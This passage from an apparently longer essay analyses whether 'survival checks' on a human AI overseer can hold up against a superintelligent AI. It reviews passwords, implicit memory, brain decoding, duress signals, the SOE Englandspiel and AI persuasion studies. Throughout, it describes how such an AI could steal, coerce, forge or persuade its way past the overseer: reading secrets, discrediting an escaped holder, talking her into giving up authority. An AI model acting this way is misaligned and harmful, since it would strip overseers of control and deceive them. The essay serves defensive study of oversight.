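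*Towards Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2014) describes a much stronger scheme. The holder memorises a random digit for each of, say, 100 pictures. Each challenge shows fourteen of them. The holder adds the secret digits of two pictures, uses the last digit of the sum to pick one of ten others, and adds that picture's digit to the digits of the remaining two. The last digit of this second sum is the answer. Blocki memorised the digits for 100 pictures in about two hours and, after some practice, needed 7.5 seconds for each one-digit answer, so a ten-digit reply would take a little over a minute.

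Blocki and colleagues tried to break the method by giving an equation-solving program 10,000 challenges with their answers and two and a half days on a desktop computer. The program failed to find the 100 digits. They also proved that a broad class of attacks needs a very large number of answers. But their general security claim rests on a conjecture, and they say it gives no protection against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Such an adversary would need a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of pictures. A hundred one-digit answers can carry as much information as a hundred secret digits, so in principle ten monthly replies of ten digits could be enough to determine everything Duarte had memorised, with only the difficulty of the calculation preventing it.

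The method also assumes that the adversary can watch the computer showing the pictures but cannot alter the challenges or choose its own. This assumption is reasonable for someone logging in to a bank on a borrowed laptop, but it is harder to accept when the adversary runs the network that delivers the challenges.

Blum and Vempala acknowledge a similar limit. They allow the adversary 10²⁴ steps of computation, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of January 2017 about sixteen weeks. They propose a calculation that people could do in their heads and that a computer could not reverse within that limit, but they have not proved it safe and can say only that they know of no quick attack. They note that computers improve every year while "human brains remain the same old model", so the limit has to rise and the human has to do more work to stay ahead.

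### A secret the holder can use but not describe

So far the holder has always known the secret, and so could reveal it under threat. Cryptographers call this kind of coercion rubber-hose cryptanalysis. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) asked whether people could carry a secret that they were unable to reveal. They turned to implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being aware of it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance.

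The secret in the experiments is a sequence of key presses in a computer game. Circles fall down six columns, and the player must press the matching key, S, D, F, J, K or L, just as each circle reaches the bottom. The game adjusts its speed so that the player hits about 70 per cent of them. Most of the circles follow a repeating sequence of 30, though the player thinks they fall at random. After enough repetitions the player gets slightly better at this sequence than at others, and a computer can measure the difference.

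Bojinov and colleagues designed the sequences to be hard to notice. No key comes twice in a row, and every possible pair of different keys appears exactly once. With three keys, for example, the loop S D F S F D contains SD, DF, FS, SF, FD and DS once each. Six keys make 30 such pairs, so each sequence has 30 items. No key or pair is more common than any other, so a player can gain an advantage only by learning groups of three or more keys. About 248 billion sequences fit these rules, which gives the figure of 38 bits.

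In training, the player sees the secret sequence three times, followed by 18 items from another sequence. Five rounds make a block of 540 items, and the full training is seven blocks, or 3,780 items, which take 30 to 45 minutes. To log in later, the player completes another 540 items, which takes five or six minutes. In these, the trained sequence and two unfamiliar ones appear equally often and in random order. The system accepts the player if they score clearly higher on the trained sequence than on the unfamiliar ones.

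A later version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, published in 2014, reports three experiments with people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the first, 35 people took the test straight after training. They hit 79.2 per cent of the circles in the trained sequence and 70.6 per cent in other sequences, a difference too large to be chance. But a login system has to recognise individuals, and the difference was statistically clear in only 25 of the 35.

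The second experiment tested how long the learning lasts. After one week, the test detected it in 15 of 32 people, and after two weeks in 49 of 80 people from a separate group. The second group's test was twice as long, so the higher rate doesn't mean that memory improved. The group averages still showed clear learning at both points, and Bojinov and colleagues saw little further forgetting in the second week.

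Participants did have a faint awareness of what they had learned. When asked to rate from 0 to 10 how familiar several sequences looked, they gave the trained one 6.5 on average and unfamiliar ones 5.15. Bojinov and colleagues argue that a difference this small would not let anyone recite 30 items, which seems right. Participants who rated the trained sequence as more familiar did no better at playing it.

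A captor could still try to extract the secret piece by piece. There are 150 possible groups of three keys, and each secret sequence contains 30 of them. If trained people played those 30 noticeably better, a captor could identify them and reconstruct the whole sequence. In the third experiment, 34 trained people played every group of three ten times. They scored 73.9 per cent on groups from their own sequence and 73.2 per cent on the rest, which is not a reliable difference. This is encouraging, but it covers only groups of three. In later tests by the same team, people did play familiar groups of four or more keys better. A patient captor might use these longer groups to learn parts of the secret, although there are 750 possible groups of four and each needs many repetitions.

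### What the 38 bits measure

Anyone who could test guesses against a published hash of a 38-bit secret could find the secret in four minutes. Bojinov and colleagues avoid this by publishing nothing, so an attacker can test guesses only on a trained person they have captured. They calculate that an attacker who tested each of 100 captives nonstop for about a year could try ten million sequences, with about a 1 in 25,000 chance of finding a right one. That much testing might also erase the captives' memory of the secret.

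Passing the login test is much easier than finding the sequence. A skilled player who doesn't know the sequence could pick one of the three at random, play the other two badly on purpose, and have a one-in-three chance of passing. Bojinov and colleagues suggest training people on four sequences and hiding them among eight unfamiliar ones. There are 495 ways to choose four out of twelve, so the chance of guessing correctly falls to 1 in 495, or about 9 bits. That may be enough if a guard detains anyone who fails, but an AI that could try again every few minutes without consequences would probably get through within a couple of days.

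The test also often fails to recognise honest users. It missed 10 people in 35 straight after training and more than half of users a week later, so it would constantly raise false alarms for a colleague abroad who relied on it. Longer training and longer tests would help, but Bojinov and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and don't claim to have solved this.

Later researchers got better recognition rates with other kinds of implicit memory. Joudaki, Thorpe and Vargas Martin (2017), in *System-Assigned Passwords You Can’t Write Down, But Don’t Need To*, had 30 students search for a T among many Ls on a screen. Some layouts repeated, and the students found the T faster in those without knowing why. Training took about 15 minutes. The test recognised every student on the first day, 88 per cent two days later, and 86 per cent a week after that.

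Joudaki and colleagues calculate that a student's secret set of layouts has about 2⁵¹⁰ possibilities, but when they checked each student's reaction times against the other students' secrets, about 9 per cent of the attempts passed. By re-sampling the same data, they found a shorter test that let through only 0.8 per cent of such attempts while recognising 90 per cent of the real owners. They haven't tried that version on new people, and all 30 participants were students in a quiet laboratory. Such a high pass rate despite so many possible secrets is a good reason to ignore the number of possibilities in any scheme that judges people by how well they perform.

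*Towards Implicit Visual Memory-Based Authentication* (Castelluccia, Dürmuth and colleagues, 2017) used black-and-white images so coarse that most people can't tell what they show unless they have seen the original. According to a summary by Joudaki and colleagues (2018), the method recognised 97 per cent of real users and wrongly accepted 0.1 per cent of others, in about three and a half minutes. It was meant to spare people the effort of remembering passwords. *Trenchcoat* (2023) has a similar aim and proposes building passwords from the kind of memory people use to find their way around a house.

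*NEUROCRYPT* (Satish, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022), a student project, is the most direct successor to the 2012 game. It adds musical notes, background noise and vibration, which are intended to help people learn faster and remember for longer. The two-page abstract contains no results from users and does not specify how large a difference in score should count as a pass. On the project page, a team member reports that they have since run a user study and planned to submit a full paper in early 2025, but gives no figures. The 2012 idea has therefore had little testing in fourteen years.

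### Why the guard has to be there

Bojinov and colleagues designed their system for the entrance to a secure building, where a guard checks that a real person is playing without electronic help. This check is essential because a machine that knew the sequence could easily imitate a trained player. The guard also makes it hard to steal the sequence during the test. However, someone who fails the test has still seen all the sequences in it and could later try them on a captive. Bojinov and colleagues see some protection in how hard it is for a person to memorise 90 key presses at full speed, but a hidden camera could easily record them.

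The server that runs the test must also hold a copy of the secret sequence, so an AI that could read the server would have the secret. Duarte's colleague doesn't have this problem with her public key, which she can show to anybody without weakening it. An eavesdropper who recorded several successful logins could also work out the sequence. The usual defence is a fresh challenge each time, but Bojinov and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to build a challenge and response from implicit memory.

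They are just as clear that the system can't work remotely, because a captor could force a trained person to log in to a remote server and then take over the connection. *Chill-Pass* (2016) makes the same distinction between forcing someone to reveal a secret and forcing them to use it, and notes that implicit learning protects only against the first. Joudaki and colleagues concede that their own method has this limit, and suggest adding a panic password, a form of duress signal.

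Duarte's colleague lives abroad and has no guard to send. The AI would not need to learn Duarte's sequence. It could have Duarte play the game once a month, as well as she could, and pass her key presses along to the colleague. She could refuse to play, or play badly throughout, but she could not secretly spoil only the part that mattered, because she would not know which part it was.

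## Extracting a memorised secret from the brain or from behaviour

Duarte can consciously recall an ordinary passphrase, unlike an implicitly learned sequence, so the AI might obtain it without asking her. It could read the passphrase from her brain activity, work it out from her behaviour and the records she leaves, or take whatever copy her colleague keeps for checking. Duarte would still have the passphrase and no reason to warn anyone, and her colleague would keep receiving correct replies.

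### What a cheap headset picks up

In 2012, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues published the first test of extracting private information from the brain, *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They examined whether game software could do this to a player wearing a consumer headset that records EEG, the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp. About 300 milliseconds after someone sees something that matters to them, the EEG tends to show a small peak called the P300. A dishonest game developer could flash pictures on the screen and note which ones produced the peak.

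Twenty-eight computer science students took part. In one test, each memorised a random four-digit PIN, knowing that they would later have to enter its first digit. The screen then flashed the digits 0 to 9 for about 90 seconds, showing each sixteen times. The software's first guess at the digit was right for about 20 per cent of the students, against 10 per cent by chance. It got the month of birth right for almost 60 per cent. An early test with bank logos failed because the students recognised all the logos.

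Overall, the best method cut the entropy of the answers by roughly 15 to 40 per cent. A single digit holds 3.3 bits, so a 15 per cent cut means the headset revealed about half a bit. The students had also sat still and completed a calibration exercise, conditions that Martinovic and colleagues describe as favourable.

Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) tested the same idea with the real PINs of eight people in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*. Each person saw their own PIN and five random ones, 150 times each, while wearing a 32-electrode cap. Software already trained on that person could pick out the real PIN after five to ten showings of each code for the easiest participants and 30 to 40 for the hardest. One participant never gave a clear result. Without that training, the software needed well over a hundred showings, and a model trained on one person usually failed on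 another. Lange and colleagues concluded that extracting whole PINs was not yet a critical threat.

Both experiments detect recognition, so the software can only confirm a candidate shown on the screen. Nobody could show Duarte all 95 quadrillion possible six-word passphrases. But the 2012 experiment tested for one digit at a time, and the owner of a passphrase may likewise recognise its words separately. Its length therefore protects it less against this kind of test than against guessing.

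### Silent words and implants

A decoder that turns brain activity directly into words would not need a list of candidates. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with four people who had lost most or all of their speech to a stroke or to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. All four already had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When they imagined saying a word, the electrodes picked up a weaker version of the pattern that appeared when they tried to say it aloud.

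Three of the volunteers then used a system that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. For the two who also tried it with 125,000 words, the error rate was between 26 and 54 per cent. The team trained the system on up to an hour of imagined speech from each person, as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech.

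These volunteers wanted the machine to understand them, so a better guide to whether a secret could be stolen is what the electrodes picked up when nobody had asked for silent speech. One volunteer memorised a row of three arrows and, after a pause, moved a joystick in those directions. The team used brain activity recorded during the pause to tell, better than chance, which way each arrow pointed. The signal was stronger when the volunteer remembered the arrows as words ("up, right, up") than when the volunteer pictured them. A second volunteer showed a similar but weaker effect.

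In another test, two volunteers counted shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. This is a bad sign for the methods in which Duarte works out her reply in her head, because she would probably recall and add the digits in silent words.

Free thought was much harder to decode. When the volunteers thought about things like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the results were "an initial proof of concept more than anything", but that "we haven't hit the ceiling yet" and later, unpublished trials had gone better.

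A passphrase is probably easier to read than free thought, because it is short and fixed and its owner rehearses it in words. It is still far harder to read than the rows of arrows. Only about 64 rows were possible, or six bits, and the decoders just had to choose between two that differed in one place. A passphrase of six random words has 56 bits, and a thief needs every word in the right order.

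Kunz and colleagues also looked for ways to stop a decoder from revealing private speech. With one method, the decoder produced no text until the user silently said an unlikely keyword, "chittychittybangbang". It behaved correctly in 79 of 80 trials with one volunteer. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, likewise recommends decoding only when the user intends to communicate.

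The keyword is a good safeguard against a device that picks up too much by accident, but it would not stop an AI that controlled the device. The decoder has to process the user's brain signals all the time to detect the keyword, and whoever runs the software can delete the line of code that holds back everything else.

### Decoding without surgery

Researchers at Meta have made the most progress without implants. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 volunteers memorise short Spanish sentences and type them while wearing an EEG cap or a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, a large helmet-like machine that measures the brain's magnetic fields. Their decoder, Brain2Qwerty, got 32 per cent of the characters wrong with the scanner and 67 per cent with the cap. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that the scanner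 error rate in the journal version is 29 per cent, and 18 per cent for the best participant.

Most of the decoder's accuracy comes from brain activity rather than the rhythm of the keystrokes. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that kept the same timing, and accuracy fell from about 35 per cent to 7 per cent.

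For a second version of the decoder, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). The decoder got 61 per cent of words right on average, and Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) gives 78 per cent for the best participant. Accuracy was still improving as the team added data.

Sentences are easier to decode than passphrases because each word helps to predict the next. One participant in the first study typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the decoder, which had learned the statistics of Spanish, produced the intended "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS". For words that had not appeared in training, an earlier stage of the same decoder got 68 per cent of the characters wrong, and it decoded rare letters no better than chance. Even if the second version decoded random words as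 well as it decodes sentences, it would get six random words in a row right only about 5 per cent of the time.

That figure is for a single attempt. Duarte uses the same passphrase every month, so an adversary could combine many recordings. It could also record now and decode later, so it would not need the second version to work in real time. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that the second version cannot do so, while Meta says it can.

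A more basic problem for the thief is that Brain2Qwerty mostly reads the signals that move the fingers, so Duarte would have to be typing. Anyone who could put a scanner over her head while she typed could instead watch or listen to the keyboard. In 2023 Joshua Harrison, Ehsan Toreini and Maryam Mehrnezhad trained a model on the sound of a laptop's keys, recorded by a nearby phone, and it identified 95 per cent of key presses.

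Progress has been slower for speech. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding words from brain scans, treats typing as a separate problem and notes that non-surgical speech decoders have only recently begun to beat chance on word error rate. For silent speech, *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026) describes reported accuracies as modest and says nobody has established whether the decoders or the EEG signal limits them.

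### What a superintelligence might add

All of these systems need equipment on or inside the head, and most need the person's cooperation. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, reduced calibration to 30 sentences, but their two participants had implants and were trying to type. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) decoded imagined words better than chance from people whose recordings were not used to train the decoder, but they still had to get into a scanner and imagine words on request. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas found that people could spoil the output of a similar decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

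A superintelligence could probably write better decoding software. In a small sign of this, Meta's team has already used AI agents to improve the second Brain2Qwerty, with engineers choosing the final settings. But software can only use what the sensors record, so if the scalp signal does not contain the words, the AI would need better sensors or surgery. Sensors are improving too. According to the news site The Decoder, Meta's team found that half of the sensors gave nearly full performance, and it hopes to move to portable ones that work at room temperature.

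Nobody in these studies read a passphrase from across a room or from a person unaware of the recording. The claim that a superintelligence could do so is an extrapolation, and the published error rates cannot show how likely it is. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, made a more cautious point in a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2025): "The more we push this research forward, the more transparent our brains become."

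Fluent output can also make a decoder look more capable than it is. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose lead authors work at the company Uploading, points out that the output may be a choice from a short list, a word-for-word transcript or a reconstruction of the general meaning. A thief needs the exact words of a passphrase, so a decoder that gets only the meaning is of little use.

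### Behaviour and records

If Duarte chose the secret herself, the AI may be able to guess it without reading her brain. In 2008 a student got into the email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice president, by answering the password-reset questions. These asked for her birth date, postcode and where she had met her husband, all of which the student could look up or guess. An AI that had read decades of Duarte's messages could answer most questions about her life in the same way, and could guess many passphrases built from favourite songs or family names.

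Choosing the words at random removes this weakness. If Duarte picked the six words by rolling dice and never wrote or spoke them, nothing in her school reports, bank statements or letters is connected to them.

That protection lasts only until she uses the words. If she types them, the machine receives them, and a microphone or camera can record the sounds and movements of her typing. She can avoid typing them by working out the reply in her head, but with the simplest methods, an observer can work out the secret after a few replies. Even saying the words aloud once to check her memory is risky in a house full of networked devices.

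### The verifier's copy

An adversary could also target Duarte's colleague instead of her. In 2011 intruders broke into the security company RSA and took information about its SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute. Each code depends on a secret value stored both in the token and on a server. RSA later confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace customers' tokens. The people who carried the tokens had done nothing wrong and could not have noticed the theft.

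Digital signatures largely solve this problem, since Duarte's colleague holds only her public key. The colleague must still protect that key from tampering, because an AI that replaced it with its own could forge replies that pass the check.

Nobody can compute a digital signature in their head. If Duarte signs with a computer, she has to trust it with her passphrase. She can avoid the computer by using a memorised map of letters or pictures to digits, but then her colleague has to know the map too, or keep a list of answers worked out in advance, and the AI could steal either from her colleague.

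### Keeping a secret and using it

People who favour memorised secrets argue that a secret nobody has written down is the hardest kind to steal. Present evidence supports this as long as the secret stays in memory. A burglar can photograph a notebook and malware can copy a file in a fraction of a second, but reading a secret from memory has taken electrodes in the brain or hours in a scanner, and the results were still full of errors.

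The opposing argument is that Duarte has to use her passphrase for a survival check to work, because her colleague learns nothing if it stays in her memory. Every reply gives the AI another chance to record her hands, her keyboard or the machine that does the signing. For a monthly check, this is the stronger of the two arguments, because an AI that runs the telephone network and the factories has many ordinary ways to watch someone type and needs no advance in neuroscience.

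Duarte could keep a second passphrase that she has never typed and save it for one emergency, so that until then the AI could get it only from her head. But she would need to rehearse it, and the implants partly picked up silent rehearsal in words. Remembering it as a picture might help, since the volunteer's pictured arrows gave a weaker signal, but the electrodes covered only a small part of the brain, and another part may hold the picture just as clearly. When she finally typed the passphrase, it would prove that she had kept it until then only if the AI had not read it first, which the colleague could not check.

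## Coerced and persuaded people

A captor can order Duarte to use her passphrase, however well she guards it. The colleague is relying on premise 2, that a captive Duarte would withhold or alter the reply. If she withholds it, the captor knows at once and can punish her. She is safer with a duress signal, a reply that looks normal to the captor but warns the colleague.

In May 1966 North Vietnam put a captured American pilot, Jeremiah Denton, in front of a television camera. While answering questions, Denton blinked the word "torture" in Morse code. US naval intelligence noticed the signal, but his captors missed it because nobody in the room was looking for it. An AI could check every frame of a video against every code ever published, so Duarte needs a signal that still works when the captor is looking for it.

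### Panic passwords

A panic password is a password that someone types in place of their usual one to signal duress. *Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) examines when one would fool a captor who knows how the system works. The captor in the paper can also watch what the victim types, make the victim log in several times, and demand a list of all the victim's passwords and pick one at random.

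The best-known scheme gives the user a normal password and a panic password. It suits an office alarm, where either password opens the door but the panic password also silently calls the police. A burglar gains nothing by making an employee enter both passwords, since that guarantees the call. The burglar's best option is to demand both and pick one at random, which avoids the call half the time.

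The same scheme fails at a cash machine that dispenses marked banknotes when someone enters the panic PIN. A robber can demand two withdrawals with two different PINs, knowing that one of them will produce clean money. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different PINs within a short time, in either order. The robber can't wait for the account to reopen, but a captor with plenty of time could.

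Clark and Hengartner suggested countering a patient captor by giving the user a practically endless supply of panic passwords. The real password is five words from a dictionary, and any other five dictionary words signal panic. The captor can demand a hundred passwords and still not know whether the real one is among them. Most typing errors produce a non-word, which the system rejects. They did not test this on users and called for studies of how people would cope with it under stress.

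An AI that runs a country would be an extremely patient captor, and it would have seen the replies Duarte had earlier sent freely. Clark and Hengartner point out that a captor who knows the victim has recently used the real password can recognise the panic one. Duarte's public key makes this worse, because the AI could use it to spot a reply signed with a key from a different passphrase. She would have to put her signal elsewhere in the reply and give it a meaning known only to her and the colleague. The AI could then steal that secret from the colleague, which is the weakness that public keys were supposed to remove.

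The AI might not need to recognise the signal. Clark and Hengartner note that a captor also succeeds by convincing the victim that the captor can recognise it. If the AI had correctly predicted Duarte's behaviour for years, she would have good reason to believe its bluff, especially if it had threatened her children.

The scheme also needs a trustworthy verifier and a safe place to agree on the passwords. If Duarte could reset hers remotely, a captor could force her to do it. Clark and Hengartner conclude that in serious cases the passwords must be set in a controlled place free of coercion. The implicit-learning game similarly needs a guard in the room. Duarte and her colleague last met two years ago, so they can rely only on what they agreed then.

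Some existing products use panic passwords for a different purpose. Bandie's *pam_panic* describes a Linux login module that destroys the keys to an encrypted disk when the user enters a panic password. In 2024 GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, added a duress PIN that erases the phone. Both protect the data, but the captor soon discovers what happened, while the owner is still captive.

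### Coercion resistance in elections

Cryptographers have studied coercion most carefully in online voting, where an employer or a relative may be watching the voter. Early designs aimed to prevent voters from proving how they had voted, so that nobody could reliably buy or force a vote. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2013; first circulated in 2002) showed that, under these designs, a coercer could still order someone not to vote, make them submit a random ballot, or take their secret key and vote in their place.

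Juels and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which a voting system is coercion-resistant if the coercer cannot feasibly determine whether the voter obeyed. An ordinary signing key fails this test because a coercer who demands the key can check whatever they are given against the public key.

In their design, each voter receives a secret credential at registration, and the registrar publishes an encrypted list of all the valid credentials. A voter attaches an encrypted copy of the credential to the ballot. After voting closes, the counting authorities shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the list without learning whose they are. They discard any ballot whose credential is not on the list. A voter under threat can hand over a made-up credential, which the coercer can't test, and later vote with the real one. The coercer can see how many ballots had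 bad credentials, but other people also submit such ballots, so the total doesn't expose anyone.

This works only if the voter receives the credential without interference, most of the counting authorities are honest, and the voter can send the ballot anonymously. Juels and colleagues argue that every coercion-resistant system needs that anonymity, because a coercer who can see who voted can punish people for voting.

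A survival check is easier in one respect, because a coerced voter needs a private moment later to cast the real vote, whereas Duarte's warning would reach the colleague as soon as the AI used the fake credential she gave it. Forcing her to stay silent would also be pointless, since her silence would raise the alarm too.

In other respects Duarte is worse off than the voter. An election ends in a total that need not reveal what any one voter did, but this check is about one named person, and the AI runs the network that carries her reply. If the colleague receives Duarte's warning and contacts a government or a newspaper, the AI will probably find out and know that she sent it. The colleague therefore has to choose between keeping the warning secret and using it.

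Estonia uses a simpler defence in its national elections. People who vote online can vote again, and only the last vote counts, so a coerced voter can replace that vote later, when alone. Voters cast more than half of the ballots in the 2023 parliamentary election online. Revoting helps someone whose coercer eventually leaves, but not someone in permanent captivity.

Researchers have run at least one substantial user test of fake credentials. In 2024 Louis-Henri Merino and colleagues reported on a mock election with 150 people in Boston, 120 of whom received both real and fake credentials. Of those 120, 96 per cent understood what the fake ones were for, but 10 per cent voted with a fake one by mistake. At that rate, Duarte, who replies monthly, would send about one false alarm a year. She would make fewer mistakes with practice, but even occasional false alarms could teach the colleague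 to ignore a real one.

### The security checks that London ignored

Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), set up in 1940 to support sabotage in occupied Europe, used duress signals in the Netherlands. Its radio operators memorised security checks, deliberate mistakes they had to include in each message. If the mistakes were missing, London was supposed to conclude that the operator was in enemy hands.

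Hubert Lauwers, a radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941 with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. German police captured Lauwers on 6 March 1942 and ordered him to keep transmitting. His real check was a spelling mistake at every sixteenth letter, but he convinced the Germans that it was a misspelling of the word "stop". He then sent their messages without the real check, expecting London to notice.

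London missed the warning, and *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) uses newly released SOE files to describe what followed. SOE told Lauwers to prepare for another agent, who landed on 27 March and was captured by the Germans. More agents followed, and the Germans made captured operators transmit too. When another operator's messages lacked security checks, London radioed back, "You ought to use your security checks", which told the Germans that such checks existed. Lauwers even worked the letters of the word "caught" into the meaningless groups at the start and end of messages, with no result.

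By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London. An SOE memo the next month described a finished sabotage organisation of 62 cells and about 420 men, but the Germans controlled the whole operation. According to Lashmar and Staerck, SOE had sent 56 agents to the Netherlands by October 1943. The Germans were waiting for 43 of them, and only eight of the 56 survived. Other histories give slightly different totals.

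Premise 2 held in this case. Lauwers was not free, he altered his messages, and his captors didn't understand how. The failure was in London, and another British agency showed that it was avoidable. A few weeks before Lauwers's capture, the Germans had arrested Willem van der Reyden, an agent of the intelligence service MI6, and made him transmit. He also left out his check, and TracesOfWar's *England game* reports that MI6 then broke off contact.

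SOE had some excuse for ignoring one missing check, because tired operators forgot them and poor reception garbled messages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the check was missing from one in five of a free operator's messages and from all of a captured operator's. One missing check would then be only five times as likely from a captured operator as from a free one. Four in a row would be 625 times as likely, if a free operator's mistakes were independent of each other. They might not be, since an operator who had forgotten the training would leave out the check every time. London's reminder suggests that it assumed something like this. But SOE could have tested that assumption, and its own post-mortem found a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

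Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, described running such tests. He noticed that the Dutch messages had none of the coding errors that frightened agents made elsewhere. He sent a message so badly garbled that he thought no ordinary agent could decode it, and the reply showed that someone had. Marks reported this to a superior, who told him not to discuss it. His account comes from a memoir written decades later, but the files also show that people had raised serious doubts as early as July 1942.

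SOE's Dutch section also had reasons not to want the truth. It would have had to admit that its network was imaginary and that it had sent its agents to their captors. The admission would also have helped MI6, which later tried to use the disaster to take over SOE. Duarte's colleague could come under similar pressure after assuring governments for years that she was free.

Two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Johan Ubbink, escaped from a prison at Haaren in August 1943 and eventually reached London. Before they arrived, the Germans posed as another agent and radioed London that the two now worked for Germany. The British locked them up in Brixton Prison. The two men could give better evidence than any radio message, but the Germans had already given London a reason to distrust them. An AI could do the same to Duarte. If she escaped and reached her colleague's door, the colleague might already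 have a convincing report that she had changed sides, along with a correctly signed message from "Duarte" at home.

### Persuasion without captivity

Lauwers knew he was a prisoner, but a holder whom the AI has persuaded that all is well would never use even a perfect duress signal. Premise 2 therefore also depends on how persuasive an AI can be.

AI is already better than skilled humans at persuading people in conversations where it openly tries to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader without being told whether it was human, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

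The human opponents included 56 elite debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and were paid for their preparation time. The best performers in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
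| Elite debaters before coaching | 8.3 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their small improvement could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

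Speed explains much of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. True and false claims persuaded about equally well, and people's sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

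In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion studies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. An AI would have to continue the conversation to keep Duarte persuaded, but an effect lasting an afternoon could be enough to get her to sign one order giving away her authority.

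All of these people had agreed to chat with someone who argued a case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by an AI during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

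Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues estimate that the open conversation would shift 21 per cent of votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. Their estimate for the covert campaign is 1 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of its users never saw the subject come up, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Its arguments were also weak, typically 54 words long compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments but changed their minds no more than others did.

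Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it after the study. The difference was only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so most of them were hardly certain of this.

Duarte's position resembles the open conversation in some ways and the covert campaign in others. Overseeing the AI is her job, so the AI would not have to wait for its own reliability to come up. She would read its long reports, in which it could make as many claims as it liked. But she would know that the AI had an interest in her opinion, and she would probably hold firmer views about the AI than most people do about basic income. Velez and colleagues also restrained their chatbot to avoid suspicion, and they changed only its instructions. They warn that a determined company could achieve more, for example by training a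 model to persuade.

Neither experiment asked anyone to give up a responsibility they took seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, came closer in the 2000s with text-chat games in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer played a guard who had promised to keep it locked up. By his account, the guard let the AI out in three of five games. He never published the conversations, and a guard in a game has much less to lose than a real one, so the results show little more than that some people determined to refuse can be persuaded.

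### Is persuasion too risky for the AI?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that a superintelligence could not count on persuasion, because people are unpredictable and relying on persuading them would make the AI more likely to be detected. They propose spreading approval across several people.

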